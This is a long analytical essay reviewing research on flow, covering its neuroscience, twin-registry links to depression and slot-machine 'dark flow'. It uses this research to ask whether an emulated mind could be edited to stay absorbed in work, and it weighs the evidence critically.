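Over months and years, another problem arises because people get better at what they do. Csikszentmihalyi writes that one "cannot enjoy doing the same thing at the same level for long", and gives the example of a boy called Alex who is learning tennis. At first Alex enjoys just hitting the ball over the net, which is about as much as he can manage. As he practises, he gets bored of this, or he may meet a better player and become anxious about how badly he plays. If he is bored, he can find a harder challenge or give up tennis. If he is anxious, he can improve. In theory he could also return to easier shots, but Csikszentmihalyi thinks it is difficult to ignore a challenge once one knows about it. So Alex's wish to enjoy himself again leads him to harder tennis, where he eventually becomes bored or anxious again.

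The informational theory also predicts that a fixed task will stop producing flow once it is mastered. But Csikszentmihalyi's argument contains two claims with different consequences for an edited mind. One is that challenge must keep up with skill. An owner could meet this condition by making the work harder or by stopping the worker from improving. Csikszentmihalyi writes that Alex's first clumsy shots and his later matches are equally enjoyable, so on this claim alone, a copy that never learned might enjoy hitting the ball over the net forever. Restarting a saved copy before it improved would have a similar effect.

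He also claims that growth is part of what people enjoy. He writes that every flow activity his team studied gave people a sense of discovery, and that enjoyment involves novelty and accomplishment. He thinks flow leaves people with more complex selves, because they become more skilled and more distinctive, and feel more closely connected with others. A mind that could not learn might still feel a sense of discovery, but it would not grow. Whether this would make its life worse depends on whether growth matters in itself or only because of how it feels, and we cannot settle that question by measuring flow.

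The tennis example is an illustration, not a study of learners over time, and some evidence from working life fits it poorly. Reuteler-Maggio and colleagues found that reported challenge and skill were positively correlated over time in only 21.6% of their 60 workers. If people kept moving to harder tasks as they felt more skilled, one might expect this pattern to be common. But the study lasted three weeks, which is too short to see much growth, and a hard task may make someone feel less skilled.

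Csikszentmihalyi also describes a community that seems to have acted on the idea. Elders of the Shushwap region of British Columbia told the ethnographer Richard Kool that life there sometimes became too predictable and lost its challenge. So every 25 to 30 years the entire village moved to another part of the region, where people had to learn new streams and game trails. If the account is accurate, a varied way of life can stay interesting for decades, but even then people may want to start again somewhere new. The move also let the old land recover, so boredom may not have been the only reason for it.

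### Rico Medellin's five years

Rico Medellin, the assembly-line worker in Csikszentmihalyi's book, is a harder test, since his job hardly changed. He repeated the same operation, which was supposed to take 43 seconds, almost 600 times a day. He still enjoyed it after more than five years, or roughly 700,000 repetitions at about 240 working days a year.

Rico treated the job as an athlete treats a race. He worked out his own routine for using his tools and making each movement, and his best average for a full day was 28 seconds per unit. He partly wanted a bonus and his supervisors' respect, but he usually told nobody when he was ahead. At top speed he found the work so enthralling that slowing down was almost painful, and he said it was much better than watching television.

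So a fixed task does not have to become boring within weeks, as long as the worker can set a new target. But Rico knew he would soon reach a speed he could not improve on. He was studying electronics two evenings a week and planned to look for a more complex job once he had his diploma. Csikszentmihalyi presumed that Rico would enjoy that job just as much.

Rico's example is encouraging for an owner who hopes to keep a worker absorbed in simple work, but he is one exceptional man whom Csikszentmihalyi chose to illustrate a point. He also went home every day during those five years, and his evening classes gave him something else to get better at. An emulation with the same attitude would probably run out of ways to improve at the job in less calendar time. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, in a virtual factory that kept pace, it would live through five years in less than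 two days. Its owner would then need to find it a more complex job or make it forget the skill it had gained.

### What "permanent" could mean

Permanent flow could mean one unchanging feeling, an endless cycle of difficulty and mastery, or frequent flow with breaks. Studies of flow over time support some of these more than others.

Almost no evidence suggests that a person can have one unchanging feeling of flow. People's reports vary widely within a day, and if flow depends on alternating between difficulty and mastery, a constant version of it is impossible. Still, human brains may vary for reasons that an engineer could remove, so the absence of constant flow in people does not prove that no mind could have it. A human study could not settle the matter because researchers cannot hold a person's whole brain in one state. A person who keeps working also keeps learning, so even an hour of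 uninterrupted flow would slightly change their brain.

An endless cycle is more plausible. It would let an emulation's feelings rise and fall as a climber's do, without anyone having to hold its brain activity constant. The game experiment gives it some support, though only over 12 minutes that included rests. How good such a life would be depends partly on the low points. A moment of doubt before each move may do the climber very little harm, but a researcher who spends months failing to solve a problem is also facing a difficulty, and those months could be miserable. The cycle would also need a supply of new difficulties, as Rico's plans to leave the assembly line suggest.

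Frequent flow with breaks has the best support, because people already live this way. Rico did so for years in a job that most people would find tedious. This version is also the least useful to an owner who wants constant work, and nobody knows how short the breaks could be. Players in the game rested 10% of the time, but someone who works eight hours a day has two thirds of the day for other things, including sleep.

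Researchers could study longer cycles and shorter breaks in people, perhaps by varying the demands of a job over several months. They could not study years without breaks, because volunteers have to sleep, and sleep gives them rest, time away from the task and a chance to consolidate what they have learned. Even if a volunteer reported flow all day, every day, researchers would not know whether it could have continued without sleep.

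## Brain studies: could flow be switched on and held?

A state clamp would hold an emulation's brain in the condition that accompanies flow, without the need for a climb or a well-designed game. To build one, an editor would have to know which brain activity to hold. That activity would also have to produce flow, and the emulation would have to be able to keep working while the activity stayed fixed. Neuroscientists have mostly tried to identify this activity, and they have not agreed on what it is.

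Alameda, Sanabria and Ciria, in *The brain in flow*, reviewed 25 studies that measured or stimulated people's brains while trying to produce flow. The studies had 471 participants, about 19 per study, and nearly three quarters were men. The reviewers, who last searched for studies in March 2022, called the evidence "sparse and inconclusive". A January 2026 preprint, *Theta oscillations are associated with movement during choreographed and improvised dance*, still describes the brain processes behind flow as largely unknown.

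### Four accounts of the brain in flow

Researchers have proposed four main accounts, and each would give the editor something different to hold.

| Account | What happens during flow | What a clamp would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced prefrontal activity | Deliberate control quietens and practised skills take over | Low activity across much of the prefrontal cortex |
| Synchronised networks | Attention and reward networks work in step | The timing between the networks |
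| Locus coeruleus | Norepinephrine stays at a moderate background level, with strong bursts at events in the task | The background level, but not the bursts |
| Reduced self-related activity | Regions involved in thinking about oneself become less active | Low activity in those regions |

The neuroscientist Arne Dietrich proposed the first account in 2004. He distinguishes an explicit system, which follows rules that people can put into words and relies on the frontal lobes, from an implicit system, which carries out practised skills and relies mainly on the basal ganglia. He thinks flow requires the explicit system to become less active for a while. His account fits a pianist playing a familiar piece better than it fits Baumann and Scheffer's climber, who has to stop and plan at each new difficulty.

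Five studies tested the idea by shining near-infrared light through people's foreheads to measure oxygen in the blood of the prefrontal cortex. Alameda and colleagues report that 60 young adults doing a word-fluency task had more flow when prefrontal activity was lower. But three studies that used Tetris or a music game found higher prefrontal activity with flow, and another Tetris study found no connection. Dietrich's account fits practised performers better. In *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network*, Barnett and Vasiu (2026) describe a study of 32 jazz guitarists whose frontal lobes were less active when they improvised with more flow. The account may be right for some tasks and wrong for others, in which case a clamp that suited a musician could do serious harm to an accountant.

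René Weber and colleagues proposed in 2009 that flow arises when the brain's attention and reward networks synchronise. To test this, Huskey and colleagues scanned 18 people while they played a video game at three levels of difficulty and also responded to a second signal. Players responded to the signal most slowly when the difficulty matched their skill, which suggests that the game was taking most of their attention. Regions involved in control, attention and reward were also more active at that level. However, the theory is about coordination between networks, and reviews conflict on whether the study found it. Barnett and Vasiu report that control and reward regions became more strongly connected, while Alameda and colleagues report that a further analysis of the same data found no such increase. The abstract of a later study, included in Neuroscience News' *In the Zone*, reports only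 "qualified support" for the theory.

The third account concerns the locus coeruleus, a small nucleus in the brainstem that releases most of the brain's norepinephrine. According to *The Neuroscience of the Flow State* (van der Linden, Tops and Bakker, 2021), a person with a low background level of norepinephrine is bored or tired and responds weakly to everything. With a high level, the person responds to almost anything and is easily distracted. At a moderate level, the locus coeruleus releases norepinephrine in strong, brief bursts when something relevant to the task happens, and the person becomes engaged.

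The evidence for this is indirect, because researchers usually infer norepinephrine from pupil size. Lu, van der Linden and Bakker (2023), in *Changes in pupil dilation and P300 amplitude*, had 36 people play a memory game with four levels of difficulty. Flow and pupil widening after each item both peaked when the game seemed moderately hard. Pupils also widened more when people reported more flow, even after the researchers controlled for the game's actual difficulty, but flow accounted for only about 6.5% of the variation. The researchers had also expected a brain wave called the P300 to rise with flow, but they found no significant linear relationship between the two.

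The fourth account involves the default mode network, a group of brain regions that are active when people rest, daydream or think about themselves. Csikszentmihalyi's interviewees said they forgot themselves in flow, so we would expect this network to be less active during it. Most of the evidence comes from scanning people while they do arithmetic.

### Boredom, flow and overload in the scanner

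In 2014 Martin Ulrich and colleagues at Ulm University scanned the brains of 27 men doing mental arithmetic in three conditions. The sums were very easy in the boredom condition and far too hard in the overload condition. In the flow condition, a program adjusted the difficulty to each man's performance. The men showed less activity in the flow condition than in either of the others in the medial prefrontal cortex, which belongs to the default mode network, and in the amygdala, which is involved in emotional arousal. They showed more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus and in the putamen, part of the brain's reward system.

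The group found much the same pattern in 23 more men, and then in the 41 men described in *Role of the right anterior insula for the emergence of flow* (Ulrich, Niemann and Grön, 2022). Few other findings in this field have held up in three samples. The group has had less success explaining the pattern. *Dorsal Raphe Nucleus Down-Regulates Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Experience of Flow* used data from the 23 men to model how a serotonin-producing nucleus in the brainstem might reduce activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. The 2022 study examined whether the right anterior insula might do so instead. During flow, the insula became more closely connected with regions that control attention, but its connections with the medial prefrontal cortex and the amygdala did not detectably change.

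These men may not have felt much flow. They were doing sums in a noisy scanner, in blocks of about three minutes in the first study and 30 seconds in the later ones. They reported more flow when the difficulty matched their skill, but they may only have been less bored or less overwhelmed.

The method of adjusting the sums also makes the results hard to interpret. In the 2022 study, the sums became harder after every correct answer and easier after every wrong one, which tends to keep them at a level where people get about half right. According to the informational theory, a task should also be most absorbing at that level, because the result is most uncertain. We therefore can't tell from the scans whether the brain was responding to a balance between challenge and skill, to uncertainty or to effort.

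Barnett and Vasiu conclude from nine studies that flow consistently goes with less activity in the default mode network and more in regions that control attention. But three of the nine come from Ulrich's group and use the same arithmetic task, and in another, researchers scanned people at rest to study creativity. Reviewers even disagree about the results of a study in which 31 men played a driving game. In *Peripheral-physiological and neural correlates of the flow experience while playing video games*, Khoshnoud, Alvarez Igarzábal and Wittmann (2020) write that more flow went with less activity in the default mode network, while Alameda and colleagues write that activity increased in areas involved in that network.

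Another problem is that flow can look much like overload in recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG). Katahira, Yamazaki and colleagues gave 16 people the arithmetic task in *EEG Correlates of the Flow State* (2018). Slow theta waves at the front of the head were stronger in both flow and overload than in boredom. In *Shielding the Mind With Flow* (2025), Lingelbach, Vorreuther and colleagues had 13 people collect diamonds and dodge enemies in a computer game while silently counting certain tones. A computer program could use the brain's responses to the tones to tell the three conditions apart better than chance. But the general level of neural engagement was similar in flow and overload, even though people felt and played better in flow. An editor who matched only that general level could produce an overwhelmed mind.

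### Dopamine receptors and flow proneness

Other researchers have looked for the biological basis of flow proneness, which twin studies suggest is partly heritable. In *Individual differences in the proneness to have flow experiences*, de Manzano, Cervenka and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 25 healthy adults, using a radioactive tracer to measure the availability of dopamine D2 receptors. People with more available receptors in the dorsal (upper) part of the striatum, a region involved in reward and movement, scored higher on a questionnaire about flow proneness. Alameda and colleagues also cite a study in which people with one variant of the gene for this receptor reported more flow.

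With only 25 people, a correlation has to be about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so a study of this size that finds a significant correlation may well overestimate it. The tracer competes with dopamine for the receptors, so high availability can mean either that a person has more receptors or that less dopamine is occupying them. An engineer trying to copy the effect would need to know which mattered before deciding whether to add receptors or reduce dopamine.

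These findings concern a trait, the tendency to experience flow. The scans did not measure dopamine while people were in flow, so they are more useful for editing that trait than for holding a mind in flow.

### Attempts to cause flow

Stimulation experiments come closest to testing a clamp, because researchers change the brain first and then ask participants about flow. Two experiments used transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current is meant to make neurons easier to excite near the positive electrode and harder to excite near the negative one.

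In 2018 Ulrich's group tried it on 22 men, who did the arithmetic task in three sessions, with positive, negative or sham stimulation on the forehead, over the medial prefrontal cortex. Alameda and colleagues report that the men's flow was similar in all three sessions. In a later, exploratory analysis, the men who had reported less flow in the sham session seemed to benefit from stimulation. But people who score low in one session tend to score closer to average in another, even if the current does nothing.

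Gold and Ciorciari (2019), in *A Transcranial Stimulation Intervention to Support Flow State Induction*, had more success. They tried to reduce activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory and deliberate control, and increase it in the right parietal cortex, which helps direct visual attention. Real stimulation lasted 20 minutes, while the sham delivered a weaker current for 30 seconds. Participants who received the sham believed it was real. The 11 trained players of shooting games received both, a week apart, while the 21 untrained Tetris players each received only one. The table gives the average change in their flow scores.

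| Players and game | Real stimulation | Sham stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained players, shooting games | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Untrained players, Tetris adjusted to skill | +0.27 | −0.13 |
| Untrained players, Tetris that was too fast | +0.27 | +0.17 |

Real stimulation did significantly better than sham stimulation in the first two rows but not in the third. Both significant results are weaker than they look. The main tests have 54 and 48 degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information), far more than comparisons among 11 and 21 people should have. Gold and Ciorciari seem to have counted repeated games by the same person as independent, which makes chance differences look significant too often. The Tetris players also completed about three and a half more lines after real stimulation, so they may have felt more flow because they were playing better. That explanation fits the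 trained players less well, since their scores did not improve significantly.

The two research groups stimulated different parts of the brain, so neither study replicates the other. Alameda and colleagues found no other tDCS studies of flow and note that attempts to replicate other effects of tDCS have failed.

The evidence that stimulation can disrupt flow is about as good. In *Transcutaneous vagus nerve stimulation (tVNS) modulates flow experience*, Colzato, Wolters and Peifer (2018) stimulated the vagus nerve through the skin, which increases activity in the locus coeruleus. Their 32 volunteers did a 30-minute task twice, once with real stimulation and once with a sham, and were less absorbed with the real stimulation. Khoshnoud and colleagues cite another experiment in which a dose of the stress hormone cortisol reduced flow. If flow depends on many processes working together, it is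 probably easier to disrupt than to create.

Neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to change it, would be a gentler method. It needs a signal that reliably indicates flow. Bieri, Baumgartner and colleagues looked at theta waves and heart rate in surgeons using a simulator (*Investigation of flow state occurrence during robotic virtual reality operations*, 2025). But if theta waves are as strong in overload as Katahira and colleagues found, people who learned to increase them might just learn to strain harder.

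### Cause, effect or a sign of the task

Suppose the medial prefrontal cortex is always less active when people are in flow. The low activity might cause flow, perhaps by stopping people from worrying about themselves. It might be an effect of flow, because absorbed people have no attention left for such worries. Or the task might cause both, if hard sums quieten this region and also hold people's attention. Clamping the activity at a low level would produce flow only if the low activity were a cause of it. Otherwise, the emulation could have the brain activity of someone in flow but not the experience.

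Ulrich and colleagues acknowledge that when a brain region becomes more active during flow, they cannot easily tell whether the activity reflects the experience or the arithmetic. The inferior frontal gyrus, for example, is also active when people do hard sums in other contexts. Alameda and colleagues warn against inferring an experience from the part of the brain that is active. Activity in the putamen might indicate reward, but the putamen also helps control movement, and the men in the scanner were moving a trackball to enter their answers.

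Some studies avoid part of this problem by comparing people in and out of flow during similar tasks. Yun and colleagues had 29 experienced gamers play a shooting game for an hour and then identify the periods when they had been in flow, which totaled about 8 minutes on average. During those periods, their brains responded less to irrelevant sounds. Shehata and colleagues studied ten pairs of people playing a music game and reduced flow by scrambling the music, which made the game less enjoyable without changing the balance between difficulty and skill. Some kinds of fast prefrontal activity were weaker when the players had more flow. Differences in difficulty are less likely to explain these results than those of the arithmetic studies, but the brain activity could still be a cause or an effect of flow.

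Even if low self-related brain activity helps cause flow, it might not be enough by itself. People watching a frightening film may also forget themselves, so the low activity could be necessary for flow without making the experience rewarding.

Emulations would make causes much easier to find. An engineer could start two copies from the same saved state, give them the same task and hold one brain region's activity steady in only one of them. Any difference in their behaviour would come from that intervention. It would be harder to establish how the altered copy felt. Abuhamdeh argues that having an emotion is different from noticing it. A copy whose self-related activity stayed low might therefore be unhappy without being able to recognise or report it.

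### Holding activity still

A clamp could not hold all of an emulation's brain activity fixed, because that activity has to change for the emulation to think or work. The clamp would have to fix something broader, such as a region's average activity, and let the finer details vary. Whether that would preserve flow depends on how much those details contribute to it.

If the locus coeruleus account is right, an editor could hold the background level of norepinephrine steady but would have to let the bursts follow events in the task. Colzato and colleagues think their stimulation reduced absorption because bursts from the locus coeruleus reset people's attention. Van der Linden and colleagues associate bursts with engagement, but only when the bursts respond to the task, so the timing may matter more than the amount.

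An emulation whose background norepinephrine level never rose might also keep working on a hopeless problem. Van der Linden and colleagues describe an experiment in which people earned more money as a task became harder, but could press a button to return to easier trials that earned less. Shortly before they pressed it, their resting pupils were large and their pupils' responses to the task had weakened, which suggests that rising norepinephrine helps people abandon effort that is no longer worthwhile.

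Alameda and colleagues describe a study of 11 ultramarathon runners that comes close to a natural test of holding brain activity steady. The runners' flow rose during the first hour, fell between the first and third hours, and then stayed roughly level until the end of the sixth. Beta waves at the front of the head, which the researchers used as a measure of prefrontal activity, decreased after the first hour and then stayed low. So flow declined while this supposed sign of it barely changed. The evidence is weak because portable equipment gives poor recordings of people who have been running, and the study had no proper control condition. But it suggests that flow may not last as long as the brain activity that accompanied its start.

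The best evidence that flow needs change comes from a game about serving juice. In *The Neuroscientific Basis of Flow*, Lu, van der Linden and Bakker (2024) had 52 people stop a stream of juice at the amount they thought a gnome wanted. After each wrong guess, the game showed how far off they were. A red gnome kept the same order until the player got it right and then changed it, so errors repeatedly shrank and then rose again. A blue gnome always wanted the same amount but accepted very little error, so players were usually slightly wrong. A yellow gnome changed its order every time, so players could succeed only by luck.

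Players found the three gnomes about equally challenging, but their average flow was 4.69 with the red gnome, 4.01 with the blue and 2.99 with the yellow. They succeeded most often with the red gnome, about once every 3.4 attempts, which might explain why it produced the most flow. But success can't explain why the blue gnome produced more flow than the yellow, because players succeeded less often with the blue (once every 6.9 attempts) than with the yellow (once every 5.3). If players cared only about getting the order right, those rates give about 0.60 bits of mutual information for the blue gnome and 0.70 for the yellow, so the informational theory also wrongly predicts more flow with the yellow. The result favours the rival idea that people are absorbed when they are learning.

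With the red gnome, EEG also showed slightly stronger signs that players were preparing for each attempt. These signs tracked progress over a series of attempts rather than improvement from one attempt to the next. An editor could perhaps keep this preparatory activity high, but the players' flow seemed to come from getting better, which no fixed level of activity can reproduce. To imitate the red gnome in an emulation, the editor would have to create the impression of shrinking errors, let the emulation succeed, and then start again with something new to learn.

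## Twin and registry studies: flow and long-run mental health

Most of the studies of flow in games, jobs and brain scanners lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks. An emulation might work for decades of its own time, and a state that feels good for an afternoon could harm a mind over years. Swedish researchers can study longer periods because Sweden keeps national records of psychiatric diagnoses and a registry of twins, thousands of whom have answered questions about how often they experience flow.

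### Diagnoses among 9,361 twins

*Can flow proneness be protective against mental and cardiovascular health problems?* (Gaston, Ullén and colleagues, 2024) linked the medical records of 9,361 twins to a web survey from 2012–13, when the twins were 40 on average. The survey had seven questions about flow at work, seven about housework and personal care, and seven about leisure. A typical question asked how often the person felt completely concentrated, with answers from 1 ("never") to 5 ("every day, or almost every day"). The average score was 26 out of 35, with a standard deviation of 3.2. A person would gain one point by answering one question in each of the three areas a step higher, such as "often" instead of "sometimes".

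The researchers then used survival analysis, which accounts for when people fall ill as well as whether they do. They followed each twin from the age of 12, or from 1977 if already older, until a first diagnosis, death or January 2017. The result is a hazard ratio, the factor by which each extra point of flow proneness multiplies the risk of a diagnosis at any given age. For depression it was 0.84, a 16% lower risk per point.

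The table gives the reduction in risk per point, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparison | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 16% (14 to 18) | 16% (13 to 18) |
| Everyone, adjusted for neuroticism | 6% (3 to 9) | 5% (1 to 8) |
| First diagnosed after 2012 | 16% (11 to 21) | 16% (11 to 21) |
| First diagnosed after 2012, adjusted | 7% (2 to 13) | 7% (1 to 14) |
| Within identical pairs | 16% (5 to 26) | 13% (1 to 24) |
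| Within identical pairs, adjusted | 13% (1 to 24) | 10% (−3 to 23) |

These reductions multiply. If the ratio is the same all along the scale, someone one standard deviation above average has about 0.57 times the average person's risk of depression (0.84^3.2). After the adjustment for neuroticism, the figure is about 0.82 (0.94^3.2). The benefit would be large without the adjustment and modest with it, so it matters a great deal whether the adjustment is right.

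Neuroticism is a tendency to worry, feel low and react badly to stress. It had a correlation of −0.42 with flow proneness, and neurotic people are more likely to become depressed whether or not they have much flow, which is a reason to adjust for it. But a neuroticism questionnaire partly measures depression and anxiety themselves, and if years of frequent flow make people less neurotic, the adjustment removes some of flow's benefit. The true effect could therefore be larger than 6%. It could also be smaller, because eight questions measure neuroticism imperfectly, so the adjustment misses some of its influence.

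Another difficulty is that illness can reduce flow. Of the 498 people with a depression diagnosis, only 126 received their first one after 2012, so about three quarters of the cases came before the flow survey. Depressed people find it hard to concentrate or enjoy things, and some may have scored low because they had been ill. The new cases alone gave almost the same result, which is reassuring, but some people may already have had mild symptoms when they answered the survey.

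Flow-prone people also had fewer diagnoses of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, stress-related disorders and cardiovascular disease, but none of these associations remained significant after adjustment for neuroticism. The case for a long-run benefit therefore depends on the results for depression and, less securely, those for anxiety.

### What a comparison of identical twins removes

Identical twins who grew up together have the same genes and the same childhood home, so neither genes nor home can explain why only one of them becomes depressed. In some pairs, one twin is often in flow, or absorbed in what she does, and the other rarely is. If the twin with less flow tends to be the one who becomes depressed, or who becomes depressed first, the cause must be something the two do not share, and flow is one candidate.

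Comparing twins doesn't control for experiences that only one of them had. A bullying manager could disrupt one twin's concentration and also make her depressed. An illness, a divorce or a different education could do the same, although Gaston and colleagues found that education made little difference to their results. The comparison also doesn't show whether low flow or depression came first, since early depression in one twin could reduce her flow.

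Only pairs who differed in flow and included at least one twin with a diagnosis could contribute to the estimate. For depression, 97 of the 984 pairs did, or 96 after the adjustment for neuroticism. With so few pairs, the estimate is very imprecise. The adjusted figure of 13% is about twice the 6% for the whole sample, but its confidence interval runs from 1% to 24%, which includes 6%. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and they warn that a few of their associations would not remain significant at a stricter threshold.

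The twin comparison must also have included many diagnoses from before the survey. Complete identical pairs made up about a fifth of the sample, so only about 26 of the 126 new cases of depression would be expected among them. Excluding earlier illness would make the comparison much stronger evidence, but it would leave too few cases.

These results are easy to overstate. For example, *Finding Flow* (Roberts, Moberly and colleagues, 2026), a review of flow as a remedy for depression, describes all 9,361 participants as identical twins and gives 16% as the reduction after controlling for neuroticism.

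An earlier study, *Can flow experiences be protective of work-related depressive symptoms and burnout?* (Mosing, Butković and Ullen, 2018), points the same way. Flow proneness correlated with fewer depressive symptoms at work (0.43) and less burnout (0.34), and both associations remained within twin pairs. But the twins came from the same survey that Gaston and colleagues later used, so this is not an independent replication. The twins also rated their own flow and symptoms at the same time, so a gloomy mood that day could have affected both ratings.

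This doubt matters more for editing minds than for selecting them. An owner choosing whom to scan needs only a good prediction, and the unadjusted 16% may provide one even if flow itself does nothing, because flow-prone people also tend to be less neurotic. Raising the flow proneness of an existing mind has only the effects that flow itself causes, and the adjusted figures are a better guide to those.

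### What heritability implies about editing

Twin studies can also estimate how far genes account for differences in flow proneness. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in flow proneness, researchers attribute the extra resemblance to genes. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that they can trace to genes in this way:

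*h*² = genetic variance / total variance

Mosing, Pedersen and colleagues (2012), in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on the Relationship between Flow Proneness*, estimated the heritability of flow proneness at 0.41 among Swedes aged 51 to 66. Their previous study found 0.29 for flow in leisure, 0.33 at work and 0.35 in housework and personal care. The newer figure may be higher because it is based on the whole questionnaire, which is more reliable than its parts, and random error counts as non-genetic variance. It is also uncertain, because only 444 complete pairs answered the flow questions and identical twins were not significantly more alike in flow than fraternal twins.

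A heritability of 0.41 means that genetic differences account for 41% of the variation in flow among a particular group of people in their particular surroundings. It does not mean that 41% of any one person's flow comes from their genes, and it does not limit what an editor could change. Short-sightedness, for example, is partly heritable, but glasses correct it without altering a gene. An engineer editing an emulation would likewise change a simulated adult brain and could ignore the genes that helped to build it.

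Heritability also does not show that the whole trait is in the brain, where an edit could change it. Genes may work through circumstances, for example by helping somebody learn a skill that leads to an absorbing job. An emulation of that person might not be flow-prone in a dull job.

The same genetic influences seemed to affect flow in all three areas of life, and the differences between areas came mostly from people's surroundings. This result is more encouraging for a trait edit, because if the genes work through some general feature of the brain, a single change to that feature might make a mind more easily absorbed in many kinds of task.

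The edit could have side effects, though. Flow-prone people were slightly less fearful of unfamiliar situations and slightly more convinced that their own actions decide what happens to them. The correlations were just under 0.2, and shared genes explained nearly all of the overlap. An edit that imitated those genes might make an emulation a little bolder and a little surer that it controlled its own life, and that belief would be wrong if its owner assigned all its work. But most of the genetic influence on each trait was separate, so an editor might be able to change one trait without changing the others.

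### Following people and training them

Recent studies have tried to find better evidence of cause and effect by surveying people repeatedly. According to Florida Tech's *Flow and Well-Being*, Mao and colleagues surveyed 470 university students three times during a semester. In the title of their 2024 paper, they state that flow "fosters" well-being through psychological resilience. Such studies test whether flow predicts later well-being among people who started out equally well. But if the first measurement of well-being is inaccurate, the people with more flow may have been better off from the start. *Questionable prospective effects on burnout and exhaustion* reanalyses 23 effects from 13 burnout studies that used this method and, as its title suggests, challenges them.

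Roberts and colleagues describe a survey that bears more directly on workers who cannot leave. Sweeny and colleagues questioned 5,115 people in China during the 2020 pandemic and found that longer quarantine went with lower well-being, but not among people who had a lot of flow. People in quarantine were confined, as an emulation might be, but they could choose how to pass the time and could expect to go out again. However, *The association pathway between music practice and mental health* reports no significant correlation between flow and either stress or anxiety in a group of people with piano experience.

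Randomised trials of training give better evidence of causes, and training does seem to increase flow. Longaretti, Chéron and Zarka (2025) pooled eight such trials of mindfulness training, with 293 healthy people in total. The training typically lasted seven weeks and raised flow by about 0.78 standard deviations, although half of the trials had a high risk of bias. That would be about 2.5 points on the Swedish scale. If each point really cuts the risk of depression by 6%, the training would cut it by about 14%. This estimate is rough because the trials used other measures of flow and did not track who became depressed.

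Amnuaypol and Kleebbua (2026), in *The Effectiveness of the Integrated Flow Model Intervention on Work-Related Flow*, gave 11 employees working under pressure at an audit firm a four-week course on matching challenges to skills, setting goals, finding meaning in their work and controlling their attention. A month after the course, their positive feelings had risen from 3.30 to 4.02 on a five-point scale, while those of ten colleagues who did not take it had risen from 3.01 to 3.25. The course-takers' ratings of their own performance did not change significantly. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and people who have just taken a course on enjoying work may feel they ought to report enjoying it.

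In the largest trial, *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression* (2023), Watkins, Newbold and colleagues tested seven components of an online therapy on 767 adults who were already depressed. Each person received a random combination, so the researchers could compare everyone who had a given component with everyone who did not. Only absorption training, in which people vividly recall times when they were absorbed and plan more such activities, had a significant effect. Six months after treatment, people who had received it scored 0.54 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (90% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.97).

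Half a point is small compared with the participants' average improvement of 8.6 points, and the training had made no detectable difference at the end of treatment. The result could also be due to chance. The researchers tested seven components at two times, and with 90% intervals, one or two of the 14 results would be expected to look significant even if no component worked. A third of the participants had also dropped out by then. In *Effects of Absorption Training on Positive Activity Experiences for Individuals with Anhedonia*, a smaller study of 16 people who had trouble feeling pleasure, Tong and Watkins found no significant effect on absorption, mood or rumination, perhaps because participants' scores were already high at the start.

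Roberts and colleagues think that flow protects people by displacing rumination, the repetitive brooding that often leads to depression. Both states absorb attention and sustain themselves. People in flow attend to the task and feel they are making progress, whereas people who ruminate keep returning to an important goal they do not expect to reach. If this is right, an appraisal edit could harm an emulation. Making a job seem more important and more likely to fail might hold the emulation's attention, but would also bring it closer to the conditions for rumination, especially if it could not give up the job.

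### From frequent flow to permanent flow

The Swedish questionnaire cannot distinguish frequent flow from permanent flow. Its highest answer is "every day, or almost every day", so someone who was deeply absorbed for an hour each evening could get the same top score as an emulation that never left flow. The hazard ratios therefore compare people who have flow more or less often but who also sleep, get bored and spend time with others. The ratios give some support to raising a mind's flow proneness within the human range. Applying them to a mind that experiences only flow would be a guess, and among slot machine players, deeper absorption is associated with more depression.

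The score also averages flow across work, chores and leisure. Somebody with a lot of flow at work and little elsewhere can score the same as somebody with a moderate amount in all three, and Gaston and colleagues did not compare these two groups. An emulation that did nothing but work would be an extreme case of the first group. Perhaps people stay well because they have several sources of absorption and can turn to another when one fails.

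An engineer could run a better twin study than any registry allows by copying an emulated mind, raising the flow proneness of one copy, and following both for years. The copies would share their memories up to the edit as well as their genes and upbringing. But the engineer would need a measure of mental health other than diagnosis. People usually get a diagnosis of depression after they or someone close to them notices a problem and seeks help, and a mind in permanent flow might never stop working long enough to notice one.

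## Gambling studies: absorption without skill or growth

Slot machines are the closest existing thing to a permanent-flow edit, because their makers try to keep people absorbed for as long as possible. The games demand little or no skill, and practice does not improve the results. Psychologists at the University of Waterloo in Canada call some players' trance-like absorption "dark flow". If dark flow is good for these players while it lasts, an emulation might live well in permanent flow even if its work were easy and taught it nothing.

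### Losses that look like wins

Older slot machines take bets on a single line of symbols. Most spins lose and the machine stays quiet, but an occasional large win sets off music and animations. On newer multiline machines, a player can bet on 20 or more lines at once, and often a few lines pay something while the rest lose. A player who bets one cent on each of 20 lines might get 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays much the same music and animations as for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

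Disguised losses let a machine reward players much more often without paying out more money. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* (Dixon, Stange and colleagues, 2017) compared two games on a simulator inside a real slot machine cabinet. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and paid back 92.4% of the money bet. The table gives the results of 250 spins.

| Result | Single-line game | 20-line game |
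|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 237 | 168 |
| Loss disguised as a win | 0 | 49 |
| Win | 13 | 33 |
| Average size of a win | $3.55 | $1.23 |

The 20-line game played its winning sounds on about a third of spins, and the single-line game on about one in twenty. These figures imply that the 49 disguised losses, which looked and sounded like wins, cost a player about $4.20 in total, while the other 201 spins roughly broke even.

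A sensor under the spin button recorded how hard people pressed it, because people press harder when they are excited. They pressed about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and harder than after an ordinary loss. Music can excite people even when they know they have lost, but *Contrasting Mind-Wandering, (Dark) Flow, and Affect During Multiline and Single-Line Slot Machine Play* (Kruger, Dixon and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier findings that most novices believe disguised losses are wins, and that even regular players overestimate how often they have won.

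### What players felt

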